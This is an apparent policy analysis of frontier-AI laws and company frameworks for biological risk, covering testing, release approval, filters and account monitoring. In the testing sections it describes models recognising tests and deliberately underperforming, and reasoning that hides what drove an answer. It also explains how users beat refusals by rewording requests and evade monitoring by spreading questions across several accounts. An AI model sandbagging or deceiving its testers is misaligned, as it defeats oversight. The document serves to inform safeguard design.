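The American texts require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. In the three states, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The state laws accept a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, if it contains this information.

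Smaller frontier developers need not publish anything about biological risk. A laboratory with little revenue could release a model that is excellent at virology and publish a report that lists the model's languages but omits biological risk. The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to disclose risk assessments made under a safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework.

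Publishing at the moment of release also leaves no time for anyone to object, which matters most for an open-weight model. Under the EU Code, developers instead give the AI Office a full report on the model, normally by the time they release it, and publish a summary where that would help others assess or reduce the risk.

### Describing a practice, following it and meeting a minimum

A law can require a developer to describe its safety practices honestly, to follow the safety framework it has written, or to write a framework that meets a minimum standard. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological test before every release, and the developer skips the test for one model. If the law only requires an honest description, the developer breaks it only by concealing the omission. If the law requires the developer to follow its framework, skipping the test is itself a violation, and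 New York's law explicitly allows a penalty for this. A developer that never promised a test would violate neither rule by not testing. Only a minimum standard could require one.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. But a duty to follow the framework makes specific promises risky. In a review of its own policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A regulator would be unlikely to sue over a three-day delay, but a cautious lawyer might now advise against naming a deadline. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" discourages such vagueness, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

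The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting them, and would review the regulations every year. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, which would leave them about six months if the regulations were on time. If the regulations were as late as the federal policy on DNA screening, which took 15 months longer than ordered, developers would publish their first frameworks before any minimum existed. An unenthusiastic Under Secretary could also issue regulations that do little more than restate the nine topics.

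The FRONTIER Act restricts false statements less than the state laws do. The states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill bans only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, and only in transparency reports.

### How one company words its biological thresholds

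Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background.

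The threshold for novel weapons covers attacks with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. The model's help is measured against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is better than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, under which a model's help might stop counting once other models also provide it.

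When a model reaches the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic's framework requires filters, access controls with exemptions for trusted users, adversarial testing, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It also promises to give governments policy recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt tougher security at that point, but doesn't commit to adopting it alone.

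The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, notes that the company still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of competitors.

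Anthropic can change any part of this policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in the 26 May 2026 version of its framework. Two weeks later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5, which it found very hard to place against that threshold. The company says the revision better tracks the threat it is worried about, and that may well be true. But because the change came so close to the release, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient for the company.

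A developer could make the same kind of change to a framework required by law. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a developer could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. A better rule would let weaker commitments take effect only some time after publication and stricter ones apply immediately.

### What a regulator could enforce

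Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its legal framework under SB 53 and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Regulators therefore cannot enforce the older policy as the company's legal framework. That policy also reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, whereas SB 53's definition also covers far less severe harms. The state bans on misleading statements could still apply to what the company says about its voluntary policy.

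The table shows what would happen if the policy's wording appeared in a legal framework.

**Enforcing the wording of Anthropic's policy**

| Commitment | What a regulator could act on | What it would struggle to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for models that "significantly help" people with basic training | A failure to assess the model at all | The company's judgement that the help is not significant |
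| Filters at least as robust as its original ones | Removal of the filters | A replacement that the company calls equally robust, since "specifics may change" |
| A risk report every three to six months | A missed deadline | The report's conclusions, which the company's own executives approve |
| Tougher security recommended for the whole industry | Nothing | The company's decision not to adopt it |

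The policy's threshold for known weapons depends most on the word "significantly", which is also the hardest part to enforce. If a trial showed that a model raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 8%, Anthropic could call the gain insignificant, and a regulator would have no set figure to judge it against. A minimum standard could require developers to state in advance what result would count as significant.

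Anthropic's experience suggests a limit to specifying tests in the framework itself. In 2024 it stopped doing so because its most accurate tests changed so often. A developer could instead file the tests it will use, and the results that would be decisive, shortly before it starts testing each model. That would let the company adopt better tests but stop it from choosing the standard after seeing the results.

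### Whether companies should write their own rules

The case for letting developers write their own frameworks is strongest where knowledge changes quickly. Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", and such a list would be harder to correct in a statute than in a company policy. Compliance is also cheap, since much of the work is documenting what leading developers already do. Even a team of ten costing $300,000 each would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.6% of its revenue.

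Publication also lets employees, journalists and rival researchers compare what a company does with what it committed to do. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law would make developers publicly accountable for their commitments. It later added that companies could no longer abandon them "quietly", which is correct, although companies can still abandon them openly.

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate, calling on Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The letter is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it. Other signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. The signatories argued that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies follow best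 practice or even their own commitments, and cited that summer's incidents of AI agents escaping human oversight.

Those incidents involved hacking and loss of control, so they are weak evidence that biological safeguards are failing. They better support a claim closer to the signatories' point, that outsiders can't rely on a company's account of its own controls. A more serious objection is that no agency yet knows what test score or level of protection to require. The letter doesn't propose one, and a bad federal standard could block useful research or give companies official approval for weak safeguards.

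Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

A regulator could specify what every framework must cover without dictating the methods. For biology, it could require developers to set separate thresholds for beginners and trained people, compare the model with sources other than AI, and name the protections that follow when a model reaches a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's power to set minimum contents looks broad enough for this. Such requirements would not satisfy the coalition, because companies could still set the thresholds too high. For the largest developers, the bill adds outside reviewers who judge whether the framework is adequate (covered in a later section). Minimum contents still seem worth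 having, because they would make vague promises less attractive and an agency could tighten the requirements as the evidence improves.

### What developers may leave out

A full account of how a developer tested its model for biological risks could help an attacker. The test questions may point to the hardest parts of making a weapon, good answers may amount to instructions, and a list of a filter's failures shows where it is weak. Developers therefore need to withhold some details, but they could also use redaction to hide poor evidence.

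The state laws permit redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state does not automatically receive the original, but the FRONTIER Act requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. However, the Act also drops the word "necessary" and adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds, a term that could cover almost any safeguard.

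Officials may learn little even from the unredacted copy, because a company that publishes a vague summary has nothing to redact. The regulator therefore also needs the power to demand the underlying test results.

Developers can safely publish most of what outsiders need: the general type of task, the number of participants and their training, whether a comparison group worked without AI, whether safeguards were on, and the overall results. Hong and colleagues published this kind of information about the Active Site trial. A law could forbid developers to redact these facts but restrict test questions, model answers and details of failed safeguards to the agency and vetted reviewers.

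Anthropic's policy has a useful test for excessive redaction. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with its conclusions. However, the policy guarantees outside review of such a report only if it covers a model that has passed a separate threshold for automating AI research. For a model below that threshold, Anthropic could heavily redact the biological evidence without having to get an outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one. A law could apply the same test to biological evidence regardless of the model's other abilities.

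Sending unredacted copies to an agency creates a new risk, because a thief or a careless official could expose several companies' secrets at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials who need incident reports and reports on catastrophic risk can see them. That restriction does not cover unredacted frameworks and transparency reports, and Congress should extend it to them.

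## Requiring tests for dangerous biological capability

A safety framework can set a threshold for biological risk, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that threshold. The three state laws let developers choose the tests. A legislature that wants to require more must decide what the tests should measure, when they should happen, who should run them and what should follow a bad result.

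### What tests can measure

Question sets are the cheapest tests, because a developer can put several hundred questions about laboratory work to a model in an afternoon and repeat them for every new version. The results are most useful when a model scores badly, since a model that can't answer the questions can't give users that information. A high score is less informative now that so many models outscore the experts.

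The question sets are also small. Suppose a law set a threshold of 50% on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and a model would average 45% on similar questions in the long run. By luck, the model would score above 50% about 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. So a law should not attach serious consequences to a difference of a few percentage points on a short test. Questions also leak, and later models may train on the answers, so testers have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

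Tests of help with laboratory problems come closer to what an attacker would need, because most attempts would probably fail at the production stage. Testers can give the model a description and photographs of a failed experiment with a harmless organism, then ask specialists to grade its advice alongside advice from people, without telling them which is which. This shows whether the advice is good, but not whether a beginner could describe the problem well enough to get that advice, or could carry it out.

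In a planning test, the model drafts or improves a plan for a whole project. The specialists who grade the plan usually can't try it, so a well-written plan with one error that would make it fail may still get a good mark. These tests are better at showing whether a model notices gaps in a plan than at estimating the plan's chance of success.

A general-purpose model might also operate biological AI tools for someone who doesn't understand them. Testers can check for this by giving the model a harmless goal, such as improving an industrial enzyme, and watching whether it picks suitable software, runs it and interprets the output correctly. Only laboratory work can show whether the resulting protein functions. The test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may soon publish a better tool.

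Running all of these tests on every model would be wasteful. A law could require question sets for every covered model and the slower tests only for models that score well on the questions. Trials with people are the only direct measure of uplift, but they take months, so an agency would do better to commission them regularly on recent models than to require one before each release.

### Abilities that a test can miss

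A model may be able to do more than it does in a test. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A model that refuses half the questions will get a low score even if it could answer them correctly, so testers need a version with refusals and filters switched off. They also need to give it suitable tools, enough time to reason, and more than one attempt.

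A test's result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a hard laboratory problem 5% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but 20 attempts will produce at least one good answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An expert who can recognise the good answer benefits from the extra attempts, but a beginner would probably not know which of the 20 answers to follow. A test of the risk from experts should therefore count the best of many attempts, while a test of the risk from beginners should count the typical one.

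A model may also recognise a test and answer differently, refusing more often or giving weaker answers than it could. Multiple-choice questions about dangerous organisms are easy to recognise. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work and read the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. They can also look for odd patterns, such as excellent answers on ordinary virology but poor ones on more dangerous viruses. They can briefly train the model further on correct answers, which often brings out an ability that prompting did not. None of these checks is conclusive, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer.

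Developers have little incentive to try hard at elicitation, since a low score makes release easier. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, the testing programme would have to match or exceed the techniques people use in practice to get past safeguards, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as expert as sophisticated malicious actors. Under the EU Code, developers should match the elicitation skill of likely misusers and reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. S. 5616, the lapsed bill from Senator Romney and colleagues, would have left such matters to the agency that designed the test. At the least, a law should require a developer to disclose which version it tested, with which tools, and how many attempts it allowed.

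### When to test

Developers save copies of a model during training, and they can test each copy with a short set of questions to detect a dangerous ability well before release, while they can still change the training data or tighten security. Signatories of the EU Code run lighter tests like these at points they define in advance, such as after training has used a certain amount of compute. The results tend to understate what the finished model can do, because later training makes its knowledge easier to use.

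Once training ends, employees can use the model and a thief could steal the weights, but S. 5616 and S. 5061 (Senator Mark Warner's bill) call for an evaluation or government access only before a model leaves the company. S. 2938 likewise makes taking part in its programme a condition of release. S. 5616 would also have required developers to follow federal standards for red-teaming during training and for protecting the weights. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an otherwise enthusiastic commentary on S. 2938, objects that the government could not be sure what companies had created until they were about to release it. The September letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation signed calls for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

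If biological weapons are the only concern, internal use is less worrying than release, because employees are few and the company knows who they are. The stronger reason to test early is that the company needs the results to judge how well to guard the model's weights. Governments could reasonably require developers to run their own tests before wide internal use and to have outsiders test the model before release.

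Developers also keep changing models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools and letting them work for longer on their own. Nobody could repeat every test for every change. A law could require developers to repeat the question sets for each new version. It could require the fuller tests when scores rise by more than chance would explain, when a model gains access to biological tools or laboratory equipment, or when six months have passed since the last ones. The time limit matters because people find better ways of using a model even if its developer doesn't change it.

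### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them at any stage, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Outside contractors, such as SecureBio, often know more about biology, but the developer usually chooses the contractor, pays it and decides how long it has to test. A government agency can compel access and use intelligence about what real groups have attempted. But it also has its own interests, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed, so its testers should not report to the officials who negotiate with the companies.

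A second tester is most useful when it works differently from the first. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer's test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. If it then passes an outside test with the same error rates, the chance falls below 3%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A contractor that uses the developer's questions on the version of the model that the developer chose will probably miss the same things, so a law should let outside testers choose their own methods.

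Most current bills would rely on private organisations for this testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposal for federal oversight, questions whether that is necessary. It argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

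Governments could also station examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also calls for government agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities and health authorities set biosafety levels for laboratories. Resident examiners would see problems before the rush to release a model. But examiners who work in a company every day may come to share its outlook, so an agency would need to rotate them.

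### Voluntary access in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements with companies. These agreements let officials gain experience without waiting for Congress. But they don't cover developers that decline to sign, and CAISI can't stop a release, whatever its tests find.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 widened this voluntary system. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier version allowed 90 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as a victory for the industry. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary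 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order concerns the models most capable of hacking and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. A model that is excellent at virology could therefore fall outside the order if it is unremarkable at finding software flaws, though in practice the leading models tend to be good at both.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it but most open-source developers had not. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open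 models. The exemption may spare small developers some trouble, but a model's price has little to do with its biological danger, and open models cannot be recalled once released.

In late September, the White House and AI companies reached an accord that has no basis in statute. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

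These arrangements may not be fully voluntary, because a company that refuses access has to consider that the Commerce Department might send it an export order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. A new Senate bill would require approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. If so, companies already face something like licensing, but without published criteria or a right of appeal. Even opponents of regulation might accept that as a reason to legislate.

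### Required tests and required access

The EU Code covers testing in much more detail than the American state laws. Developers that sign it commit to running state-of-the-art evaluations and giving testers adequate time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases. They give testers versions of the model with few safeguards where the test requires it. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter in biology, where qualified people are scarce.

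The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't need the office's approval before release. Under the AI Act, the office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks.

S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing and give it 90 days to set up a programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. After testing, the department would give the developer a formal report on risks and safety measures. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

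But S. 2938 attaches no consequence to a bad result. A developer that cooperated fully could read a report that its model was dangerous and release the model anyway. The bill sets no deadline for a test, so it is unclear whether a developer that has handed over everything must wait for the department to finish. A slow programme could hold up a harmless model indefinitely if the developer must wait, and the report may arrive after the model is public if it need not.

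S. 5061 sets more definite deadlines. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would register each frontier model with NIST and give the National Security Agency (NSA) its weights and supporting software at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 a day after a seven-day notice period, and the developer could avoid them by withdrawing the model during that period. Withdrawal is an effective remedy for a model on the developer's own servers, but people could copy an open-weight model all over the world in less than seven days.

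The NSA's expertise is in codes and computer security, so it would need biologists from elsewhere. Holding the weights of every leading model would also make the agency a very attractive target for spies. Biological testing doesn't usually require a copy of the weights. Testers mainly need a version of the model without safeguards and permission to train it further, and a developer can provide both on its own computers. The company might then see the secret questions, so the agency would need a protected part of the company's system.

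Another Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access before release, but its opponents blocked it in September 2026.

### Approval before release

Some proposals go beyond access and let officials refuse a release. The most fully drafted is still S. 5616, from 2024. An office in the Commerce Department would design a biological test, and the developer would run it and send in the results. Officials could then start a review, which they would have to finish within 90 days. They could prohibit release if they found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, but would have to explain a refusal. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 90 days to decide.

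The bill measures a model against what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This only partly avoids the weakness in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Models trained with less than 10^26 operations still count as part of the baseline, so the measured risk of a larger model would shrink as these smaller models improved. The bill also doesn't specify whether the person is a beginner or a trained biologist, which could decide the result. A new version should exclude all recent AI models from the baseline and require separate measurements for each group.

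S. 5616 has another gap that would be easy to fix. It forbids releasing a model that officials have already prohibited, but it doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for their decision. Unless regulations added a waiting period, a developer could submit its results and publish the model's weights the next day.

Three newer proposals would also let the government block a model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a draft SAFE AI Act, and Representative Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards, but most of its requirements would take effect only after 18 months,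 by which time developers may have released several more generations of models. The other two would rely on independent verification organisations to judge whether a developer's protections are adequate.

**Who tests, when, and what follows**

| Measure | Who tests | When | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | US government | 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | No power to block |
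| EU Code | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | During development, before release and afterwards | More safeguards or no release, as the developer judges |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Before release | A report to the developer; advice to Congress |
| S. 5061 | NSA, with a test-bed for outside researchers | From 21 days before release | Nothing specific; fines are for failing to register or give access |
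| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Developer, using a government test | Before release, with up to 90 days for review | Officials may prohibit release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Commerce Secretary may block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | No approval, so no release |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposal) | Independent testers | Before use or release | Ban on the most dangerous systems |

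The main difference between licensing and a power to block is that, if officials do nothing, licensing keeps a model off the market while a power to block lets it go on sale. Licensing therefore protects better against a slow or timid agency, but it also makes every harmless update wait for approval. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing of powerful models in 2023, so companies and their critics have not always disagreed about the idea. In the Center for AI Policy's model legislation, independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a new Frontier AI Administration would review their work before issuing a permit.

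The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal dated 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before anyone uses or releases covered systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. A ban is simple to enforce once officials know which models it applies to, but this is hard to determine in biology because current question sets barely separate the leading models from one another.

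### What a bad result should trigger

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power to Congress. Its draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

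The word "imminent" is a particular problem for biology. Someone who gets useful advice from a model on the day of its release might still need a year of laboratory work to make a weapon. The harm would be foreseeable on that day, but a company could reasonably argue that it was not imminent. The test in S. 5616, whether developers have sufficiently mitigated the risk, suits biology better because it depends on the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. But it gives officials more discretion, so the agency would need to publish its standards first.

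A high score on a question set should trigger the slower tests. If the model also does well on those, the developer should have to add stronger safeguards and perhaps limit the riskiest functions to vetted users. Officials should be able to refuse release only if safeguards would not reduce the danger enough, which is most likely when the developer wants to publish the weights. That way, a single test score would not keep a model off the market.

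### Secrets and legal protection for testers

Unlike tests of arithmetic or coding, biological tests could themselves help an attacker. The best questions concern the steps where people most often fail, so a complete set would show an attacker where to concentrate. A model's correct answers may be even more dangerous. Testers should keep the questions and answers on isolated computers and publish only the general result.

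Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, such as intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. S. 2938 provides for classified testing, and the Energy Department has long experience of it through the national laboratories. But an engineer without a security clearance can't see which classified question a model answered and may not know what to fix, so each developer would need a few cleared employees. An agency should also keep an unclassified version of its tests, because outsiders can't check conclusions that rest entirely on secret evidence.

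Testers also worry about legal liability. They are unlikely to be prosecuted for an honest written test, because the criminal laws on biological weapons depend on intent or knowledge. Violating export rules is a more realistic risk, since a tester who shows a foreign colleague an answer containing controlled know-how may have made an unlicensed export.

Developers' terms of use forbid questions about weapons, so independent researchers who ask them might have their accounts suspended or be sued. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone. Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5616 has an equivalent protection. The test-bed in S. 5061 would give researchers subsidised access to models through the NSA, with limits on what they could publish.

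A federal law could go further and protect registered testers who follow an approved plan from lawsuits and account suspensions by the developer, and from export penalties for sharing results within an approved group. The protection should not extend to publishing dangerous answers, or to making or acquiring a controlled organism without the usual registration, because someone could then pass off a weapons project as a test.

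Government testing needs limits too. Testers should use harmless substitutes instead of making an AI-designed pathogen to see whether it works, even though the results will be less certain. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, but other countries would find it hard to distinguish making a pathogen for that purpose from weapons development, and an accident could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

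### Delay and government capacity

Developers fear delay most. If a company replaces its leading model every six months, a 21-day wait takes up about 12% of the model's time as the company's best product, a 45-day wait takes up 25%, and a 90-day wait takes up half. Scientists who would use the model to develop vaccines also have to wait. The delay could be shorter, because a developer can hand over a nearly finished version while it completes its own safety work. The agency would then only need to check that later changes had not made the model more dangerous.

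The wait will be longer if the agency has too few specialists. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need thorough biological testing, and each test takes eight specialists four weeks. That is 960 person-weeks, or about 21 full-time staff. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost a little over $6 million. Releases also bunch together, and testing three models at once would take 24 specialists.

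The proposed funding would easily cover this. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its whole office. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers, and let CAISI pay critical experts above the normal government scale, according to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office. But authorised money still has to get through the annual budget process, and tests for hacking and loss of control would compete for it. Recruitment is probably the harder problem, because few people understand both virology and AI, and developers want to hire them too.

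The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model but let the developer release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement restrains developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with the evaluations. Removing the deadline would solve that problem, but an understaffed agency could then hold back every model in the country.

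As a compromise, the law could give the agency 30 days and let most models go ahead if it has not finished by then. The agency could extend the period once, by another 30 days and with written reasons, if the developer had found warning signs in its own tests or planned to publish the weights, because a missed danger would do the most harm in those cases. An outside check that takes a month and a few dozen specialists seems a modest burden for a second chance to catch a mistake, provided that Congress funds the agency before the requirement takes effect.

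## Requiring safeguards and controlled access

Tests show what a model can do, but its safeguards determine how much of that the public can use. The three state laws let developers choose those safeguards. If a model stays on the developer's servers, a law could require the developer to train it to refuse dangerous requests, use filters, monitor accounts and check users' identities.

### Refusals and filters

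Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and for answering similar harmless ones, so that it learns roughly which requests to refuse. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the model can judge a request by little more than the words of one conversation, and a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

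Refusal rates also depend on the requests in the test. SecureBio's 66% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a different set of requests, so the two numbers don't show that Muse Spark was safer.

Safeguards also block some harmless work. Richter tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 73 harmless science questions, and it blocked three, which were about storing protein samples and growing bacteria. With so few questions, the true rate of blocking harmless questions could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The rate is probably higher for biologists, because the test covered about twenty subjects and all three blocked questions were about biology.

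A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks the questions going into a model and the answers coming out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules about which biology requests are dangerous and which are harmless, then train the filter on examples developed from those rules. They include a safety margin, so the filter also catches some requests that are very likely harmless. When the filter detects a restricted request to Fable 5, the less capable model Opus 5 answers instead. This fallback is only as safe as Opus 5, which also needs safeguards because Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for known weapons.

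Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement included no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened protection.

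Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of what they are missing. Mythos 5.1, a version for vetted users, designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the 10–15% typical of the field. A team that needed ten working designs would test about 20 instead of about 80. A biologist using Opus 5 may do better than the typical rate, however.

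### What to do with a flagged conversation

Suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model in one month, and 10 of them are malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 malicious conversations and 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000 innocent ones.

Malicious conversations are so rare that only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the filter makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most one innocent conversation in a million.

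Blocking an answer on this evidence is reasonable, since each of the 10,000 innocent users only loses one answer or gets a weaker one. But the burden falls more heavily on professional researchers. If they have 100,000 of the conversations and get 8,000 of the wrong flags, the filter interrupts 8% of their conversations and about 0.02% of everyone else's.

Human review is affordable too. Reviewing the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours a month, which is work for 11 full-time reviewers with some knowledge of biology. Nearly all of these conversations would be innocent, so a developer should wait for human review before closing an account.

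Referral to the police requires much stronger evidence. If the developer forwarded every flag, the FBI would receive about a thousand innocent conversations for each malicious one, and some harmless researchers would end up in police files. The table shows two more checks. Reviewers forward 90% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the innocent ones. Investigators then check the whole account for signs such as a false identity, and forward 90% of the remaining malicious cases and 2% of the remaining innocent ones.

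**How further checks change the value of a flag**

| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| Passed on after an account check | 8.0 | 2 | 80% |

About ten referrals a month, eight of them correct, would be useful to the police. But the police would not see two of the ten malicious conversations, although the filter probably still blocked the answers. The calculation also assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, but a legitimate scientist who studies dangerous organisms may look suspicious at every stage. A law could require referral only after human review, with an exception for users who state that they intend to hurt people.

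### Monitoring accounts and protecting privacy

Someone planning an attack would probably need many answers, which gives a developer many chances to notice. If an attacker needs 20 answers and a filter catches only 30% of such requests, the chance of getting all 20 without a flag is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. So a developer that investigates accounts after a few flags can stop a project that the filter alone would mostly let through. The real chance of escaping notice is higher, because a wording that works once will probably work again, and an attacker can spread the questions across several accounts. Identity checks make it harder to open those accounts.

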